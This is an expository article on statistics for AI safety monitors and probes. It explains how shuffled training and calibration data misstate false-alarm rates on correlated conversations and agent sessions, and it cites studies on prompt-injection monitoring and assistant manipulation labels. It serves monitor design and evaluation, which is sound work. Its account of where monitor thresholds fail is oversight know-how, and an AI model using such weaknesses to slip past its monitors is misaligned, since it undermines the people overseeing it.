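# Monitors and probes trained on shuffled data and run on correlated conversations and agent sessions

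## What shuffling assumes and what a correlated stream changes

A safety monitor scores a language model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. Companies run monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, hidden instructions that hijack an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line), and simpler failures such as a model stuck repeating itself. Some monitors are themselves language models. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes for every token (a word or a piece of one). Probes add little computation because the model computes those vectors anyway.

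Developers mostly train and test monitors on separate examples in random order. In use, a monitor scores the tokens and turns of a single session (a whole conversation or agent run) in order. Each score resembles the one before it, because the text stays on its subject and the model computes each activation partly from earlier tokens. The usual calculations for choosing a threshold and predicting its false-alarm rate don't account for this resemblance. The omission sometimes hardly matters, but it can also make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it is easy to attribute the error to the wrong cause.

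### From scores to alarms

The plainest probe is a weighted sum. It takes the activation vector $h_t$ at token $t$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds an offset $b$ and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that tokens from harmful text score near 1 and tokens from benign text score near 0. It usually does this by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this kind of training on sequences of activations, with one vector per token from a middle layer of the network.

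*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines clear terms for what happens after training. A scorer gives every position a score, using only information available at that moment. A monitor is a scorer with a threshold. It flags each position whose score reaches the threshold, and the first flagged position in a response is its first alarm. Software can respond to an alarm immediately. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs probes during live generation and can abort a request before the next token.

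A monitor of this kind makes thousands of small decisions in one session, so its "false-positive rate" could mean the share of benign tokens it flags or the share of benign sessions it flags. An aggregation rule connects the two rates by turning many token scores into one session score. Under the maximum rule, a single flagged token flags the whole session, while under a mean rule, one high-scoring token barely changes the session score. Most of the problems below come from having the per-token rate but needing the per-session rate.

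### Where the shuffling happens

Shuffling is first used in training. Gradient descent, the procedure that fits the weights, works through the data in small batches, and programmers shuffle the rows so that each batch looks roughly like the whole dataset. For a probe, a row is often one token's activation, separated from the rest of its conversation. Shuffling these rows is fairly harmless, since the average loss over a fixed set of rows is the same in any order, but it does limit what the probe can learn. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, point out that an algorithm fed a randomly reordered stream can still learn means and variances but not trends. Shuffling also makes the training set look larger than it is, because a million tokens from a thousand conversations fill a million rows but carry much less information than a million independent examples.

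The data is then split into training and test sets. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a manual page for a popular Python library, documents a tool that shuffles all samples before splitting them, ignoring any groups they belong to. If the samples are turns, most conversations end up with turns in both sets, and the test score partly reflects recognition of conversations seen in training. The manual recommends splitting grouped data by group. De Negri and colleagues did this with prompts. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts and put all the responses to a given prompt in the same set, whether training, validation or test.

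Setting the threshold is the last place where this assumption matters, and the most consequential one for alarms. The common method is to pool scores from many benign conversations and set the threshold so that 0.1% of the scores lie above it. Pooling discards the boundaries between conversations, so nobody can tell whether the top 0.1% came from a hundred conversations or from two. De Negri and colleagues instead choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of healthy responses with any alarm within a limit of 1%, 5% or 10%. Calibrating on whole sessions follows the same idea.

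### Two assumptions in one abbreviation

All three habits assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. The scikit-learn manual describes this as a single generative process with no memory of the samples it has already produced, and says the assumption rarely holds in practice.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. and requires only that the joint distribution stay the same when the examples are reordered. Suppose each conversation has its own baseline level of suspicion, and the scores of its turns scatter independently around that baseline. The turns are exchangeable, because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because one high score is a reason to expect more. If each score depends directly on the one before it, the turns are not exchangeable either,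 because reordering them would break up runs of similar scores. Read and Žliobaitė describe a stream in random order as i.i.d. This is slightly too strong, because random order guarantees only exchangeability, and the shuffled turns of a single conversation still share its baseline.

Exchangeability and independence support different guarantees, which need different amounts of calibration data. Suppose a developer scores each of 19 benign sessions by its maximum and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores. If a new benign session is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1 in 20. That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the true false-alarm rate for the set actually drawn may be higher. To be 95% confident that this rate is at most 5%, the developer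 needs 59 independent sessions, because $0.95^{59}$, the chance that all 59 miss the top 5% of the distribution, is just under 0.05. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) derives this minimum for activation monitors on agents and notes that it requires independence as well as exchangeability. The 59 units must therefore be sessions or tasks, since tokens from one conversation are not independent.

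### Dependence and drift

Read and Žliobaitė distinguish two ways that data can fail to be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Concept drift is a change in the process that generates the data, so the data are no longer identically distributed. Temporal dependence means the data are not independent, which can happen even when that process doesn't change.

Dependence alone does not change the flag rate per token. The expected number of flagged tokens in a session is the sum of each token's chance of being flagged, even when the tokens are dependent. If every benign token has a 0.1% chance, a thousand of them produce one flag on average, and over enough conversations the flagged share settles at 0.1%. By itself, dependence also leaves the monitor's calibration unchanged. It does affect how the flags are spread over time and across sessions, and how far an estimate from a finite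 sample may be from the true value.

When the distribution itself changes, the result is calibration drift, a growing gap between the error rate someone set the monitor to and the rate it shows in use. In an invented example, a developer sets the threshold on conversations of up to 1,000 tokens, at a token false-positive rate of 0.1%. Past that length, benign text scores a little higher, and the rate is 0.3%. A session of 5,000 tokens then collects 13 flags on average instead of 5. Calibrating on ten times as many short conversations would not fix this, although more conversations do fix the problem of dependence.

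The false-positive rate depends only on how benign material scores, so not every change in the data affects it. If harmful requests become twice as common while the benign ones stay the same, the rate doesn't change, although a larger share of the alarms will be correct. The rate rises if benign users take up a new subject that the probe scores as suspicious.

Topic can cause either dependence or drift. Conversations stay on their topics, so scores within one conversation are correlated. If the mix of topics in use matches the mix in the calibration data, this is dependence, and the overall rate holds. If the mix differs, it is drift. Scores climb in both cases when a conversation turns from cookery to chemistry, so only a comparison across many conversations can separate the two. Read and Žliobaitė reserve "drift" for changes nobody could have foreseen, so they treat summer heat as part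 of the concept of weather. Their definition would exclude scores that rise predictably with position in a conversation. But a threshold set on short conversations is still wrong for long ones, so such cases count as calibration drift here.

One of Gao's results shows how hard it can be to diagnose why a threshold misses its false-alarm target. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Each case had ten sampled attempts and counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt was flagged. Gao distinguishes two possible obstacles: too few independent units to determine the threshold, and a mismatch between the calibration and deployment distributions. More calibration data can fix a shortage of units but may not fix a mismatch. On another benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench,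 the procedure set no threshold because only 23 independent benign units were available, and the same formula requires 29 even at a 10% false-alarm budget.

### What a correlated sample is worth

The average of $n$ independent scores with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Positive correlation makes it larger, because when one score is too high its neighbours tend to be too high as well, and the errors pile up instead of cancelling. The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give an average of the same precision. For a series whose distribution does not change over time, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for fluid-dynamics simulations, gives the general formula:

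$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the autocorrelation at lag $k$, the correlation between scores $k$ tokens apart. A simple model makes the sum easy. In a first-order autoregressive series, each score's deviation from the mean is $r$ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation then fades geometrically, $\rho_k = r^k$, and for a long series the formula shrinks to

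$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbours. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) contains the exact variance from which this follows. For 1,000 tokens it gives:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Effective sample size | Standard error, compared with independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 333 | 1.7 × |
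| 0.9 | 53 | 4.4 × |
| 0.95 | 26 | 6.2 × |
| 0.99 | 5 | 14 × |

(The short formula is a little harsh in the last row. The full sum gives 5.6.)

The formula should use the correlation of whatever one is averaging. For the share of flagged tokens, that is the correlation of the series of zeros and ones recording whether each token was flagged, which is usually less correlated than the underlying scores. A common shortcut for estimating how long correlation lasts is to take the lag at which the autocorrelation first drops below $1/e$, about 0.37. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026), which applies the same correction to Apollo 17 radio data, notes that in strongly correlated series this shortcut counts about twice as many independent samples as there are. Correlation also makes smoothing less effective, since averaging 20 neighbouring scores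 removes much less noise when those scores are positively correlated.

A small effective sample size can also look like drift. If 1,000 correlated tokens carry only as much information as five independent ones, the mean score will often differ noticeably from one stretch to the next without any change in the underlying distribution. Read and Žliobaitė illustrate this with thermometer readings from near Paris, whose mean, variance and trend all seem to shift as more readings arrive. A drift test that assumes independent scores will therefore raise too many false alarms when scores change slowly, even if their distribution is stable.

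Correlation within groups calls for a different formula, one that comes from trials in which whole classrooms or clinics receive a treatment together. If each group has $m$ members, and any two members of a group have correlation $c$, the variance of the overall average grows by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,c$$

In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) work through an example with groups of 20 students and a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many students. They call it a category error to treat grouped data as independent. The correlation may well be higher for conversations. With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. A thousand such conversations hold 20,000 turns but give about as much information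 as 3,000 independent ones. If the monitor flags 2% of the benign turns, the 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 2.2% when the turns are treated as independent, and from 1.5% to 2.5% after correcting for the correlation.

A correlation of 0.3 would be high for a classroom, where *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Conversations always differ in size. For groups of unequal size, the guide suggests using the mean size for $m$ when sizes vary little, or the largest size to be cautious.

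The two formulas differ in how much information a longer session adds. In the autoregressive series the correlation fades with distance, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the information. In the grouped model it never fades, and a conversation can never carry more information than $1/c$ independent turns. At $c = 0.3$, 20 turns are equivalent to 3.0 independent turns, and 200 turns to 3.3. Real conversations probably mix the two patterns, with a persistent baseline and short-lived swings around it. Where the baseline dominates, a better estimate requires more conversations, because longer transcripts add almost no information.

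### False alarms in a session of 1,000 tokens

Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token and raises an alarm if it flags any token in a session. In a benign session of 1,000 tokens, the expected number of flagged tokens is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$.

If each of the 1,000 tokens independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance that all of them pass is $0.999^{1000} = 0.368$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Now suppose flags come in alarm clusters, which are runs of nearby flags with one cause, such as a paragraph about pesticides. If a cluster contains 20 flags on average and the expected number of flags is still one, the expected number of clusters is 1/20. The session then behaves as if it had 50 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%.

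| | Independent flags | Clusters averaging 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flagged tokens per session | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 63% | 5% |
| Average flags in a session that has any | 1.6 | about 20 |
| Sessions with a false alarm, out of 10,000 | about 6,320 | about 490 |

Clustering means that fewer users are interrupted, but it doesn't remove the flags. They fall on one session in twenty, and each of those users gets a burst of them.

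The independence formula causes problems when a developer uses it to choose a threshold. To keep false alarms to 5% of these sessions, the developer would set the false-alarm rate per token at about 0.005%. With clusters of 20, the share of sessions with false alarms would then be about 0.26%. The threshold is far stricter than necessary, so the monitor misses harmful sessions it could have caught within the 5% limit.

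Dependence can also raise the false-positive rate for the whole unit above what independence would give. Gao shows that with $n$ chances at a false-positive rate of $p$ each, the unit's rate can lie anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or to 1, if $np$ is larger). It equals $p$ when all the chances misfire together or not at all, and $np$ when no two ever misfire together. For ten chances at 5%, independence gives 40.1%, and the possible range is 5% to 50%. For the 1,000-token session the range is 0.1% to 100%, so the token rate alone barely constrains the session rate.

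Longer sessions are more likely to raise a false alarm even when nothing drifts. With clusters of 20 and the same 0.1% token rate, a session of 10,000 tokens has a 39% chance of a false alarm, against 5% for 1,000 tokens. An operator who sees alarms eight times as often in long sessions might conclude that the monitor has lost its calibration. The operator can check this by measuring the share of tokens flagged at each position. If that share is flat, the alarm rate is higher only because longer sessions have more tokens that could be flagged.

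Clusters also make the estimate of the token rate itself less reliable. At a 0.1% flag rate, a calibration set of 10,000 benign tokens should contain ten flags on average. If flags come in clusters of 20, that is an average of half a cluster, and the set has a 61% chance of containing no flags, compared with about 1 in 20,000 if flags were independent. The developer would need about two million benign tokens to see a hundred separate clusters.

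### The extremal index

The ratio of 50 to 1,000 in the worked example is an extremal index, written $\theta$, which is a number between 0 and 1. The term comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare peaks such as floods and heatwaves. *Some Variations on the Extremal Index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives Ross Leadbetter's definition. It considers a series whose distribution doesn't change over time, with a threshold that rises as the series grows longer so that the expected number of crossings stays at $\lambda$. The chance of no crossing tends to $e^{-\lambda}$ if the values are independent and to $e^{-\theta\lambda}$ if they are dependent, provided the limit exists. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of at least one crossing is about 63% for an index of 1 and about 5% for an index of 0.05, as in the worked example.

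In the usual cases $\theta$ is one divided by the average cluster size, and the reason fits in a line. Cut the series into blocks. The average number of crossings in a block that has at least one equals the expected number per block divided by the chance of having any:

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \approx \frac{\text{block length} \times P(\text{a given value crosses})}{P(\text{the block has a crossing})}$$

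With a session as the block, that is 1 divided by 0.049, or about 20.

The index also determines how crossings are spaced. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* that when values are independent, crossings of a high threshold approach a Poisson process. They occur at a steady average rate, and the wait for the next one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. When crossings cluster, a share $1-\theta$ of the gaps are short ones inside a cluster, and the rest follow an exponential distribution with a much longer mean. This is a result of Ferro and Segers that Auld and Papastathopoulos (2019) build on in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences*. In the example, 95% of the gaps last a few tokens and the other 5% average about 20,000. The mean gap is 1,000 tokens, the same as under independence, but very few gaps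 are close to that length.

The runs estimator is the usual starting point for estimating the index from data. It ends a cluster whenever a chosen number of consecutive values, called the run length, stay below the threshold, then divides the number of clusters by the number of crossings. Suppose a monitor flags tokens 102, 103, 104, 107, 640 and 641. With a run length of 3, the two unflagged tokens at 105 and 106 do not end the first cluster, so the six crossings form two clusters and the estimate is 0.33. With a run length of 2, those tokens do end it, so there are three clusters and the estimate is 0.5. Auld and Papastathopoulos name this sensitivity to the run length as the method's main difficulty. For a monitor, the run length sets how many unflagged tokens must pass before an operator would count the next flag as a new incident.

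How strongly peaks cluster depends on more than the correlation between neighbours. In one simple model of river flow, each value is the larger of a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the last value and a fresh shock. *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (2024) derives an index of $1-\alpha$ for this model, so $\alpha = 0.95$ produces the clusters of 20 used above. For the autoregressive series of the effective-sample-size formula, the index depends on the distribution of the noise. When the noise follows Student's t-distribution with $a$ degrees of freedom, where large shocks are fairly common, Buriticá and colleagues give an index of $1-|r|^{a}$ for the size of the values. At $r = 0.95$ and two degrees of freedom, the clusters therefore average about ten. With Gaussian noise, where large shocks are very rare, the index is 1 for every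 $r$ below 1, which means that in the limit peaks come one at a time, as they would in an independent series.

That limit can mislead anyone setting a real threshold. After a crossing at height $u$, the series tends to fall back towards the mean by $(1-r)u$. As $u$ rises, this drop grows relative to the noise and a repeat crossing becomes unlikely, but this happens very slowly. At $r = 0.95$ and a threshold that 0.1% of the values exceed, a value at the threshold falls back on average by only half a standard deviation of the noise. The next value then has a 31% chance of crossing, compared with 0.1% if the values were independent.

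Auld and Papastathopoulos simulated a milder Gaussian series, with neighbour correlations cycling between 0.25 and 0.75 and a true index of 1. At a threshold that 5% of the values exceed, in series of 10,000 values, 95% of their estimates fell between 0.66 and 0.82. At a threshold that 0.1% exceed, in series of a million, 95% fell between 0.86 and 0.95, still below the true value. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2015), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes*, regard it as a major weakness that the limiting index does not capture this kind of clustering. They instead use an index for a particular threshold, defined as the chance that, after a crossing, the next $m$ values all stay below the threshold. One divided by that chance is the average cluster size at that threshold, with $m$ as the run length. For a monitor, the index should be calculated at the threshold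 the monitor will run at.

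## How strongly the turns of a conversation depend on one another

The examples above used invented correlations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured real ones in 202 conversations that four German-speaking users held with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each made up of a user's prompt and the model's reply. The shortest conversation has 5 pairs, the longest has 507, and the median is 35. One user supplied 79.1% of the pairs.

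Schessl computed 66 metrics on these turn pairs, such as how far the meaning of the text had moved since the last pair. A language model also labelled each pair for manipulation by the assistant, ideas that user and assistant had built up together, and the redefinition of established terms. None of the metrics uses activations, but a probe that scores every turn produces the same kind of series.

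### Persistence that comes from the arithmetic

The average lag-1 autocorrelation within a conversation ranged from -0.393 to 0.922, depending on the metric. Much of that range comes from how the metrics are calculated. Two neighbouring averages over the last five turns share four of those turns, so they have a correlation of 0.8 even if the turns are unrelated. A running total includes every earlier turn and adds only one term at a time, so its autocorrelation is close to 1. Neighbouring differences of independent values have a correlation of -0.5, because a high value at one turn raises the difference from the turn before and lowers the difference to the turn after.

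| Metric | Lag-1 autocorrelation if the inputs were independent | Measured by Schessl |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | near 1 | 0.92 |
| Average over the last five turns | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exponential average, newest turn weighted 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Single-turn value (dissimilarity of prompt and reply) | 0 | 0.11 |
| Change in that value since the last turn | -0.50 | -0.39 |

Schessl found the same order in three public collections of human conversations, where autocorrelations were 0.58 to 0.96 for running totals and -0.58 to -0.44 for differences. Smoothing a monitor's scores therefore makes them persistent regardless of the text.

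The labels are also correlated from one turn to the next, with median lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.35 for manipulation, 0.31 for jointly built ideas and 0.16 for redefined terms. Some of this correlation may come from the labelling process, because the judge labelled 30 turns at a time and each new batch began with its last five rows of labels.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found persistence without using a judge. They assembled 20-turn conversations from benchmark questions, ordered so that each question resembled the one before it, and classified the answers by matching phrases. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The difference, 0.57, is the lag-1 autocorrelation of refusal if each turn's label depends only on the previous one. The same difference was only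 about 0.12 for hallucination.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average gap across six datasets fell from 0.31 to 0.06. For one of the models, they also compared answers to the same question after different histories and found gaps between 0.03 and 0.20. Models seem to repeat what they have just done, but much of the persistence probably comes from neighbouring questions being alike. Whatever the cause, a test set of shuffled turns contains very little of this persistence.

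### Why the product of the two autocorrelations matters

A common way to check a turn-level score is to correlate it with a label across all turns. The one-series formula for effective sample size applies to an average, but it can be adapted to a correlation in a few steps. Scale both series to mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products $x_t y_t$. If the two series have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between two such products $k$ turns apart is $\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$, the autocorrelation of the score times that of the label. Putting this into the formula for an average gives

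$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use essentially this expression, and *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) credits the underlying idea to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. When both series are first-order autoregressive, with lag-1 autocorrelations $r_x$ and $r_y$, the sum shrinks for long series to

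$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r_x r_y}{1+r_x r_y}$$

If either series has zero autocorrelation, the product is zero and the ordinary test needs no correction, however persistent the other series is. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates for climate records that if both autocorrelations are 0.9, the variance of the correlation is 9.5 times what it would be for independent data. The one-series formula would give a factor of 19.

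Schessl gives the example of a conversation with 200 turn pairs. The metric has an autocorrelation of 0.8, the label has an autocorrelation of 0.33, and the correlation between them is 0.15. The product of the two autocorrelations is 0.264, so the effective sample size is $200 \times 0.736/1.264 = 116.5$. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the metric and label were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

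| Treatment of the 200 turn pairs | Effective sample size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | 200 | 0.034 |
| Two-series correction | 116.5 | 0.11 |
| One-series correction | 22.2 | 0.50 |

The correlation is 0.15 in every row, but it is no longer significant after the two-series correction. The one-series figure is much too pessimistic here because it is calculated as if the label never changed.

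### Resampling whole conversations

The two-series formula accounts for persistence from turn to turn but not for the baseline that all the turns of a conversation share. These baselines differ a lot in Schessl's corpus, where differences between conversations made up 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label. That share would be about 3.5% for a label with an autocorrelation of 0.35 if every conversation had the same baseline.

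A bootstrap over whole conversations accounts for both kinds of dependence without modeling either. Schessl drew 202 conversations with replacement from the original 202, pooled their turns and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 2,000 times. The p-value is roughly twice the share of repetitions in which the correlation had the opposite sign from the original. Drawing single turns instead would break up the conversations and make the result look far too certain.

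One of the running totals had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turn pairs. The correlation changed sign in 58 of the 2,000 draws, for a p-value of 0.059, although it would have been overwhelming evidence of an association if the pairs were independent. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's own averages from both series, the correlation was 0.024. The metric tended to be somewhat higher in conversations with a lot of manipulation, but it was almost no help in identifying which turns were manipulative.

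Schessl ran 113 tests of this kind. When turns were treated as independent, 65 associations were significant after a standard adjustment for running many tests. Only 35 of these remained significant under both the two-series correction and the bootstrap, so 46.2% failed. All 65 passed the two-series correction, so every failure came from the bootstrap. Differences between conversations are the most likely reason, though Schessl's comparison does not isolate them. A metric's autocorrelation was also a poor guide to whether its association would fail. Among the tests on the manipulation label, the failure rate was 50% both above and below an autocorrelation of 0.25.

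The 46.2% figure depends on how the data are prepared. Several metrics have no proper value at the start of a conversation, and when Schessl kept the placeholder values there instead of treating them as missing, the share was 36.1%. The first version of *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, from April 2026, reported 42%. An association that fails the stricter procedure may still be real, since the procedure also misses some weak but real associations.

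Even the 35 that passed reflect differences between conversations more than changes from turn to turn. After each conversation's averages were removed, 21 of them lost more than half their strength or changed sign. A monitor that has to raise an alarm at the right moment in a session needs a relationship that holds from turn to turn within that session.

Smoothing a metric can strengthen its correlation with a label, but treating turns as independent overstates how precisely that correlation is known. An exponential average raised the correlation between one metric and the manipulation label from 0.048 to 0.093. The 95% interval for the smoothed metric's correlation ran from 0.074 to 0.111 with turns treated as independent, and from 0.047 to 0.137 with whole conversations resampled. Both intervals exclude zero, but the second, which accounts for dependence between turns, is more than twice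 as wide.

Resampling conversations does not correct for scores whose distribution changes with turn position. One metric measured the change in a quantity computed over the last 20 turns. While that window was filling, the change was positive in 2,719 of 2,723 cases, and the manipulation label was rarer than in later turns (15.5% against 29.6%). These two patterns produced a correlation of -0.127, which passed the bootstrap easily because every resampled conversation had the same kind of opening. Once the window was full, the correlation was 0.008. No correction for dependence would have revealed that the scores were not identically distributed.

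### False findings in simulation and replication on held-out conversations

Schessl also simulated corpora of the same size in which the metric and label were unrelated, so a sound test at the 5% level should find an association about 5% of the time. A test that treated turns as independent found one 4.7% to 5.7% of the time whenever one of the two series had no autocorrelation, as the product formula predicts. The false positive rate reached 20.1% with a label autocorrelation of 0.35, and it was 70.6% with autocorrelations of 0.95 for the metric and 0.97 for the label.

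With the two-series correction alone, the rate rose as high as 52.0%, partly because short conversations give autocorrelation estimates that are too low. A true value of 0.95 was estimated at 0.78 on average. Also requiring agreement with the bootstrap kept the rate at or below 6.2% in every case. The simulated conversations had no individual baselines, so these rates reflect only turn-to-turn persistence.

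Schessl tested which findings would replicate by splitting the data before anyone had labelled the held-out part. In the 152 conversations set aside for exploration, 35 associations passed the stricter procedure (not quite the same 35 as in the full corpus) and 21 passed only the ordinary test. In the 36 held-out conversations, 10 of the 35 (28.6%) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 2 of the 21 (9.5%). This favours the stricter procedure, but the evidence is limited because the associations share conversations and labels, Schessl settled on the data preparation after seeing the first held-out results, and one user again supplied most of the turns.

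### Where the correction changes little

The stricter procedure overturned almost none of the associations in the public collections. None of 23 failed in DailyDialog, a set of written everyday dialogues, and none of 11 failed in MELD, a set of multi-party conversations labelled for sentiment. In Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, 1 of 19 failed (5.3%). Many of the metrics were as persistent as in Schessl's own data, but the labels, which record whether an utterance is emotional, negative, a question or a listener's "uh-huh", had average autocorrelations between -0.35 and 0.03. The ordinary test works well enough here because the product of the metric's and the label's autocorrelations is near or below zero and each collection has a thousand or more conversations.

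These collections therefore fit the two-series formula, and they show that a turn-level test on conversations can be sound. A misuse label probably behaves more like the manipulation label than like the presence of a question mark, because an attack or a harmful project tends to last several turns.

Results can also stay significant when accounting for dependence makes them less precise. Schessl took 133 transcripts of counselling demonstrations, labelled by human experts, and computed intervals for 24 correlations by resampling either single utterances or whole recordings. Resampling whole recordings widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.725, which corresponds to an effective sample about a third of the apparent size, and by as much as 4.005 for a running total. It also reduced the number of intervals that excluded zero from 22 to 17.

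Simple per-utterance measures had almost no autocorrelation in these transcripts, yet their intervals widened by factors of 1.32 to 1.86. A low lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore not enough to show that turns can be treated as independent. A shared baseline would explain the widening. The intervals of differenced measures, in which any constant baseline cancels, widened by a factor of 1.35 at most.

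### What four users can show

Resampling conversations assumes they are independent, but 140 of Schessl's 202 conversations come from one person. If baselines differ between users, the effective sample size is smaller than 202. For an average over all turn pairs, the effective number of users is about 1.6, calculated as one divided by the sum of the users' squared shares of those pairs.

Leaving out one user at a time produced shares of failed associations from 43.3% to 67.5%, and eight of the 35 associations that had passed changed sign in at least one of these runs. Four users are enough to show that treating turns as independent can badly overstate the evidence in a real corpus, but not how often this happens elsewhere or which metrics detect manipulation in people generally. The link between a metric's construction and its persistence is better supported, because it follows from arithmetic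 and also appears in the public collections.

### Dependence between sessions

Turns within a session can depend strongly on one another even when sessions are almost independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran language-model agents through 30,820 retail and finance missions, each a separate run that ordinary code marked as a success or a failure. For 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, they listed the outcomes in execution order and looked for streaks of failures. The largest lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.0546 in absolute value. The largest design effect, calculated from the autocorrelations at the first ten lags, was 1.15, so intervals that assume independent missions are at most about 7% too narrow.

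Within a mission, by contrast, failures were strongly dependent. When one copy of a Mistral model handed its work to another, both failed on 36.3% of missions, against 14.6% if their failures had been independent. Both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one did. A bad handoff can spoil the second agent's work, but copies that never saw each other's output still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed. This dependence is between two agents on one task rather than between successive turns, but it affects counting in the same way, because two verdicts from one mission provide little more information than one.

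The missions were nearly independent partly because Bhardwaj and colleagues assigned tasks by a hash of the mission's identifier, which works like a shuffle, so neighbouring missions had unrelated tasks. Real users come back to the same subject, and an attacker whose request fails may try again in a new session. A developer who calibrates on whole sessions should therefore check whether sessions from the same user are correlated and, if they are, resample users instead of sessions.

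## Classifiers tested on shuffled and on ordered data

Treating turns as independent made the intervals around Schessl's correlations too narrow but didn't shift the correlations. A classifier's test score, however, is itself too high when dependent examples fall on both sides of a train-test split, and adding more records from the same people or conversations doesn't correct it. Researchers who recognize human movements from sensor data have measured this bias since at least 2015. Data-stream researchers found a related problem in data kept in order. If labels come in long runs, a rule that ignores every input can outscore a trained classifier.

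### Neighbouring windows on both sides of a split

In human activity recognition, a program cuts sensor signals into short, often overlapping windows, and a classifier labels each one with an activity such as walking or sitting. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) explains how a random split leaks test data into training. Suppose three consecutive windows share most of their readings, and the middle one goes into the test set while the outer two go into training. The classifier will then have seen nearly all of the test window during training, usually with the same label. Windows that don't overlap leak too, because neighbouring stretches of a long walk look alike. In a random 80:20 split, 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in training, because both neighbours land in the test set only 4% of the time.

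*Let's (not) stick together* (Hammerla and Plötz, 2015) compares ordinary random cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, with a version that removes the dependence between adjacent segments. Scores were significantly lower with the second version on two datasets, across a variety of features and classifiers. The drop was especially large for prolonged, repetitive activities, as one would expect if similarity between neighbouring segments inflates the ordinary scores.

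Tello and colleagues trained the same type of model on three datasets, using both kinds of split for each. They measured F1, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Dataset | Kept together in the grouped split | F1, random split | F1, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (motion and door sensors in a home) | All windows from one day | 95.2% | 56.6% |
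| PAMAP2 (body sensors, 9 people) | All windows from one person | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| MHEALTH (body sensors, 10 people) | All windows from one person | 98.0% | 85.8% |

Milan has the largest drop, even though its grouped split separates only days and the training and test data come from the same household. Each window held 30 sensor events and started one event after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared 29 events. Taking morning medicine and taking evening medicine happen in the same room and trigger the same sensors. The classifier recognized these two activities more than 72% of the time with a random split and less than 23% with the grouped split. The grouped figures for the other two datasets are less precise because each comes from two test subjects.

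Tello and colleagues list 18 papers from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. One reported an F1 of 100% on a smart-home dataset for all but one window size, and attributed "better generalization" to shuffling the data before the split.

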